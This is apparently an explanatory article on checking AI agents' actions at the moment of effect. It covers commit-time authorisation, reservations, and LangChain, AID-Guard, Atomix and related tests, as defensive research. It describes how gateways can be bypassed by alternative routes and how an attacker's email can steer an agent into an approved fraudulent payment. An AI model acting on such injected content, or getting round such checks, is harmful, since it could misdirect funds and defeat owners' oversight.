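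The service that makes the change is the natural place for the last check because it controls the record. A bank that also holds the owner's approval can lock both records while it checks the approval and moves the money. If the owner revokes the approval before the bank locks the records, the bank refuses the payment. A revocation that arrives later has to wait until the money has moved, so the approval is still in force when the payment happens. In Santos-Grueiro's test, a revocation that arrived between the check and the write had to wait for the write to finish when there was a lock, but without one the write went through after the approval had been revoked.

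The assistant's software can't do the same from outside, because it can't stop the bank's records from changing. The version check that Zhang and colleagues tested on files has the same limit unless the check and the action happen as one atomic step.

The service also receives requests that never went through the earlier check. In one test with LangChain, Santos-Grueiro put a check in front of the agent's tools and another inside the ticket service. The ticket service refused three changes that the first check had not stopped. For one, the approver had withdrawn approval after the first check. Another targeted a different ticket and came from a tool that needed no approval. The third went straight to the service.

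### Five conditions for one change

Santos-Grueiro calls the proposed rule commit-time authorisation. At the moment a service makes a change, it must have at least one complete justification for that exact change. A justification must meet five conditions, although a policy can omit the facts, dependencies or path where they don't matter.

| Condition | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| A live approval | The owner approved the payment and has not withdrawn the approval |
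| Current facts | The supplier's account number is the same as before, and nobody has paid the invoice |
| Finished dependencies | A second manager has signed off, if the firm requires it |
| An exact match | The payee, amount and other arguments are the ones the owner approved |
| A path still in use | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that produced the payment |

The exact match corresponds to the second premise, the current facts to the third, and the live approval and the path to the fourth. Checking all of these in the same step as the change ensures the fifth holds. None of the conditions concerns the first premise, which is about why the agent made the request.

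All five conditions must hold for the same justification. If *C* is the set of justifications that come with a request, the service may make the change when

there is some *J* in *C* such that every condition holds for *J*.

A weaker rule is easy to write by accident:

for every condition, there is some *J* in *C* for which it holds.

The weaker rule lets one justification supply the live approval and another supply the current facts.

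The stronger rule requires only one valid justification. If one manager withdraws approval for a payment but another has approved exactly the same payment, the second approval is enough. The protected services in these tests correctly made changes in such cases. A firm that wants both managers to agree can make the second approval a dependency.

### Two approvals for ticket 42

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show how the weaker rule goes wrong. Suppose an agent plans to close ticket 42, a customer's complaint. A manager gives approval 3 for closing the ticket at version 7. The customer then adds a message, which moves the ticket to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for closing version 8, but reconsiders the new message and withdraws approval 4. Nobody withdraws approval 3, because it was for a version that no longer exists.

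| | Is it still in force? | Is its version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

A program that checks each fact separately looks for a live approval to close ticket 42 and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that the approved version is current and finds the record for approval 4. Both records are genuine and up to date, so the program closes the ticket. But nobody currently approves closing it at version 8, and the manager decided against closing it at that version.

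Records from different justifications can get mixed without any forgery. One service may store approvals and another ticket versions, and the program that collects the records may fail to track which ones belong together. The proposed remedy is to put the identifier of its justification on every record and have the checker refuse any mixture. In the LangChain tests, this took seven lines of code in the checker, and when Santos-Grueiro removed the check, the request with mixed records went through.

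The mistake has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 fixed advisories involves it. It can also be prevented more simply by recording the ticket's version in the approval, which lets the service reject approval 3 without looking at any other record. Identifiers are more useful where the service that issues approvals can't confirm every fact an approval depends on.

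### Why If-Match misses a withdrawn approval

HTTP, the protocol that programs use to communicate with web services, has long had a standard way to avoid overwriting newer work. Using a header called If-Match, a program sends the version of a record it last saw along with the change it wants to make. The service makes the change only if the record is still at that version, and it does the comparison and the change atomically. This check would have protected the newer file that an old approval overwrote in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

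If-Match doesn't check approvals, though. Suppose ticket 42 is still at version 7 and the manager withdraws approval 3. The withdrawal changes a record in the approval service but doesn't change the ticket, so the agent's request, which gives version 7, still matches and succeeds.

Santos-Grueiro tested several defences with approvals in one service and tickets in another. Only the approval changed, while the target, the requested change and the ticket's version stayed the same. Each result in the table was the same in all 15 runs, three with each of five models.

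| What happened to the approval | No check | If-Match | Second check, not atomic | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| It ended before the second check | Applied | Applied | Refused | Refused |
| It ended after the second check | Applied | Applied | Applied | Refused |
| Another valid approval replaced it | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

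A correct system would refuse only in the two middle rows. The reservation did this, but the ordinary second check missed the later withdrawal. It isn't surprising that the runs agreed, because each model had already written its request when the approval changed, and the rest depended on the software. The table is therefore good evidence about which designs work, but it doesn't show how often approvals end at a bad moment.

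The problem would be easier if one service held both the tickets and the approvals, since it could check both under a single lock. Many firms can't arrange that, because their ticket and approval software may come from different companies.

### Reservations that outlast a withdrawal

When two services hold the records, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived permission to make one exact change once. The approval service first checks that the justification is complete. The reservation specifies the change, the versions of the ticket and the policy, an expiry time and a number the approval service has never used before. The agent's software sends the reservation to the ticket service. In one step, the ticket service checks that the reservation matches the request, is still valid and is unused, then marks it as used and makes the change.

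With a reservation, the ticket service no longer has to check whether the approval is still in force, so it can act on an approval that the owner has withdrawn. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was valid through time 12. The owner withdrew the approval at time 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation at time 12 and refused it only from time 13.

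The delay has a limit. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the ticket service can accept it no later than

τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued it. The error counts twice because one clock may be fast and the other slow. For a reservation of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to one millisecond, the limit is 302 milliseconds.

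Strictly speaking, the fifth premise is still false during that time, because the owner's permission can end between the approval service's check and the effect. The reservation supports only the slightly weaker claim that the permission was in force a fraction of a second earlier. Most owners would accept that for an invoice. An owner who wants a withdrawal of permission to take effect immediately would need reservations that the approval service can cancel, or two services that coordinate every change. Either would probably make the ticket service depend on the approval service being available at the moment of the change.

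In the 300 runs summarized in the table, every withdrawal came before the approval service had issued a reservation. An owner withdrew approval while a reservation was valid only in the test with the simulated clock.

A shorter reservation reduces the risk but causes more valid changes to fail. Santos-Grueiro measured this with sixteen workers changing different records at once. When a single program handled all sixteen, almost no change finished within 100 milliseconds, mainly because requests queued there. With a separate program for each worker, about 96 per cent finished within 100 milliseconds and more than 99 per cent within 300. An expired reservation does no damage, since the software can ask for another. A reservation of about a third of a second therefore seems practical for services in the same data centre, though services further apart would need a longer one.

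### Tests with LangChain approvals

LangChain shows the model a record when the model writes its request, takes the approval later, and runs the call without rechecking the record or the approval. Santos-Grueiro tested what happens if something changes in between. Five models each worked through five such cases, and 23 of the 25 runs reached the change. In those runs, the models had requested 28 writes, and LangChain applied all 28 without authority. In matching runs with those checks added, it applied none.

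A more careful model would not have helped, because the models had no turn between the change and the write. A refusal gave them a chance to respond. In 20 runs with the four larger models, they always read the record again first, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

The check in front of the tool stopped all 28 writes, leaving none for the atomic check in the ticket service to stop. These changes happened while the approval was pending, so any fresh check before the tool ran would have been enough. The evidence for needing an atomic check comes from the other tests, in which the approval ended after the earlier check had passed.

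In a larger set of 120 runs, the models attempted 131 writes. The protected system applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Sixteen of those refusals came from the over-strict rule that tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even an edit to a part the agent had not read blocked the write.

A complete change with a reservation typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds on a desktop computer and on rented cloud machines, which is very little next to the seconds a model takes to decide what to do. CommitGate, the general-purpose checking software, took on average less than a millisecond longer than simpler custom software that made the same checks and used the same reservations. That difference therefore doesn't include the time taken by the checks and reservations themselves.

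### What the machine-checked proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved that the design works in a mathematical model, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One theorem shows that every change a protected service makes has a complete, valid justification at that moment. Another shows that a service can accept a reservation only once, and only for the change the reservation was issued for.

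The main theorem assumes that every protected change goes through the checking service and that the check and the change are one indivisible step. It still holds if the policy leaves out a fact that matters, because it guarantees only that the service followed the policy. Concluding that the change was really authorised therefore also requires assuming that the policy is complete.

The proofs need further assumptions to show that someone gave a live approval for the record's current version. They assume that the services that issue approvals and other records are honest, that nobody can forge those services' signatures, and that no two justifications share an identifier. They also assume that each justification gives the version that was current when the approver agreed. One of the prototypes with separate services instead used the version that the agent had seen. The two versions were the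 same in every test, but the proof wouldn't cover a system in which they differed.

The proofs assume that changes are atomic, which is fairly safe because databases have made changes atomic for decades. They also assume that no change can reach a firm's records by another route, which takes much more work to ensure. The proofs don't show that the Python programs in the tests match the mathematical model or recover correctly after a crash. They do rule out a flaw in the rule's logic, which testing alone couldn't do.

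### Other designs from 2026

Santos-Grueiro asks whether a complete justification exists at the moment a service makes a change. Other researchers have focused on the agent's overall permissions, requests whose results are unknown, and multi-step tasks.

Shajari attaches version numbers to a trading agent's orders to detect changes in the agent's overall authority, but a single approval can end without affecting that authority. In one example, the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and one order for $8,000 also needs clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws the clearance, the agent's limit is still $10,000, so the version number doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it. The prototype also checks orders at a gateway in front of the broker, and Shajari warns that an early check at a gateway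 can't make a delayed action safe.

A request can also cause trouble after it has passed every check. For example, if the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant may pay again. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) propose a system that checks the exact request and the current state of the target, then prevents the approval from being reused until the result is known. It allows a replacement only after the service confirms that the original request had no effect and can't take effect later. In 40 trials of this sequence, using the payment company Stripe's test mode and the email service Resend, they found no duplicates.

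However, the AID-Guard prototype added about 3.9 seconds to a typical action. Its strictest form allowed only calls that exactly matched a list, and each only once. Under this form, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks, down from 41 without protection, and one running on Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Tong and colleagues counted 38 failures on tasks that the agents had completed without protection. In 33 of these, the agent used a permitted tool with arguments that differed from the list. An exact rule also refuses harmless variations, which makes this a more severe version of the problem with unread ticket fields.

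Looser permissions seem to help agents complete more tasks. In a later set of runs, Tong and colleagues compared the strict list with permissions that allowed some variation in the arguments and up to three uses. DeepSeek completed 22 tasks instead of 12, and Qwen completed 26 instead of 17. No attack succeeded under either rule.

When a task has several steps, the system must decide when each effect becomes final. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until every step has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work is still running. It sent no emails in 500 trials where the task failed or was called off, and it sent the email in all 500 trials where it should have.

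Atomix doesn't check whether a task still has approval, although developers can add their own check just before the effects become final. Santos-Grueiro tested Atomix with and without such a check. In ten runs without it, Atomix's own conditions were met and it published the result every time, but six of the publications had no valid approval. With the check, the system made the four authorised publications and refused the other six. It refused two of those at the last step, because the approval had ended after an earlier check.

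| Design | What it checks | Where it makes the last check | If the owner withdraws late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time authorisation | One complete justification for the exact change | In the service that makes the change | The service refuses, unless it accepts a reservation issued earlier |
| Authority version numbers (Shajari) | Whether the agent's overall authority has changed | In the prototype, at a gateway before a simulated broker | The prototype misses the withdrawal of a single approval |
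| AID-Guard | The exact request, the approval and the target's state | Where the software sends the request, with help from the outside service | A request already sent may still take effect |
| Atomix | Whether the whole task is ready to become final | Between the agent and its tools | The effects become final unless developers add a check |

These designs can work together, as the test with Atomix shows. For the invoice, the firm would want commit-time authorisation to stop the payment if permission has been withdrawn, and something like AID-Guard to avoid paying twice if a reply is lost. Atomix would add little, because paying one invoice is a single step.

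### When the bank doesn't cooperate

The biggest practical objection is that the outside service has to take part, and the owner can't make a bank accept reservations or check an approval stored elsewhere. A firm can instead put its own gateway in front of the bank and give only that gateway the bank token. The gateway can check the firm's records and release the payment in one step, but the firm's commit point is then the moment the request leaves. If the owner withdraws permission after that, the request may still take effect. Tong and colleagues accept the same limit when AID-Guard sends requests to an independent service.

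AID-Guard can retry safely only if the service recognises a repeated request and can report what happened to the first one. Some services can't do both, so AID-Guard keeps the approval on hold and sends nothing more until somebody finds out the result of the first request. This is the right choice for a large payment, but an owner whose supplier is waiting for money may find it hard to accept.

A gateway is also useless if the agent has another way to reach the bank. Tong and colleagues checked 39 items in their test system that could affect whether such a route existed, such as credentials and network connections, and confirmed that each was under control or irrelevant. This check would miss any route that was not on the list. Alternative routes are a serious problem for coding agents, which can often run any program on the user's computer and use any passwords stored there.

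### Facts that a policy leaves out

A service enforces only the conditions that somebody has written down. Suppose a user lets an agent spend 20 dollars to rent an isolated, read-only computer from a cloud provider. The price is within the limit, the payment is valid and the provider delivers on time, but the computer comes with administrator access and can send data to outside networks. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this example to show that permission to buy something doesn't determine what the agent may do with it.

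Zhu and Wang's system keeps a newly acquired resource out of the agent's reach until software has worked out what the resource can do. The agent then needs a single-use permit for each effect, which the system rechecks and uses up at the moment of the effect. They tested the design with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. It completed both of the harmless cases, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. The design also covers the case where the agent cancels a purchase and gets a refund but the password that came with the purchase still works, which a spending limit would miss.

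Adding conditions isn't always an improvement, because a strict policy also refuses harmless requests, as the whole-ticket rule did. The facts that matter for a payment are fairly easy to list, such as the payee, the amount, the account and whether the bill is still unpaid. Listing them is much harder for a request like "tidy up the project folder", where almost any file might matter to somebody.

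### Effects that nobody can hold back

Software can hold an email until the last moment, but it can't guarantee that two emails will either both go out or both be held back. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, the task is half done, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software between the agent and its tools can't prevent this. The services that send the emails would have to support all-or-nothing sending, which ordinary email doesn't. When this happens, Atomix can only stop, record what has gone out and alert someone.

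Effects that software can reverse may still have consequences. A hotel, for example, sees a booking before the agent cancels it, and may charge a fee. Atomix therefore depends on a developer labelling each effect correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled emails, 300 of the 500 that should have been held back were sent.

Giving away information is harder still to control, because the request itself can be the effect. If an agent types a firm's confidential plans into a search engine, the search company has them as soon as the query arrives, even if the agent never uses the results. A check before a later payment or edit comes too late. Santos-Grueiro says that the guarantee does not cover information an agent has already disclosed, and that requests that disclose information need a check before they are sent.

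### Permitted calls that an attacker chose

None of these checks tests where the idea for an action came from. Suppose the owner has approved the 600-euro payment that a stranger's email led the agent to propose. The approval is still valid, the account number hasn't changed since, the payment matches what the owner saw, and the task is still running. Every condition of commit-time authorisation holds, so the bank pays the stranger.

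Tong and colleagues observed a mild form of this. For each of the two models, AID-Guard let through six calls that were part of an attack, because the same calls were on the list for the user's own task. These calls only read information, such as a list of chat channels. The attacks also needed calls that weren't on the list or that the agent had already used up, and AID-Guard blocked those, so no attack succeeded. A fraudulent payment may need only one call, which leaves no later call to block.

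The bank or gateway could also require the account to appear in the firm's supplier records, as a CaMeL policy can. That would stop some of these payments, but the first invoice from a new supplier would still need a phone call.
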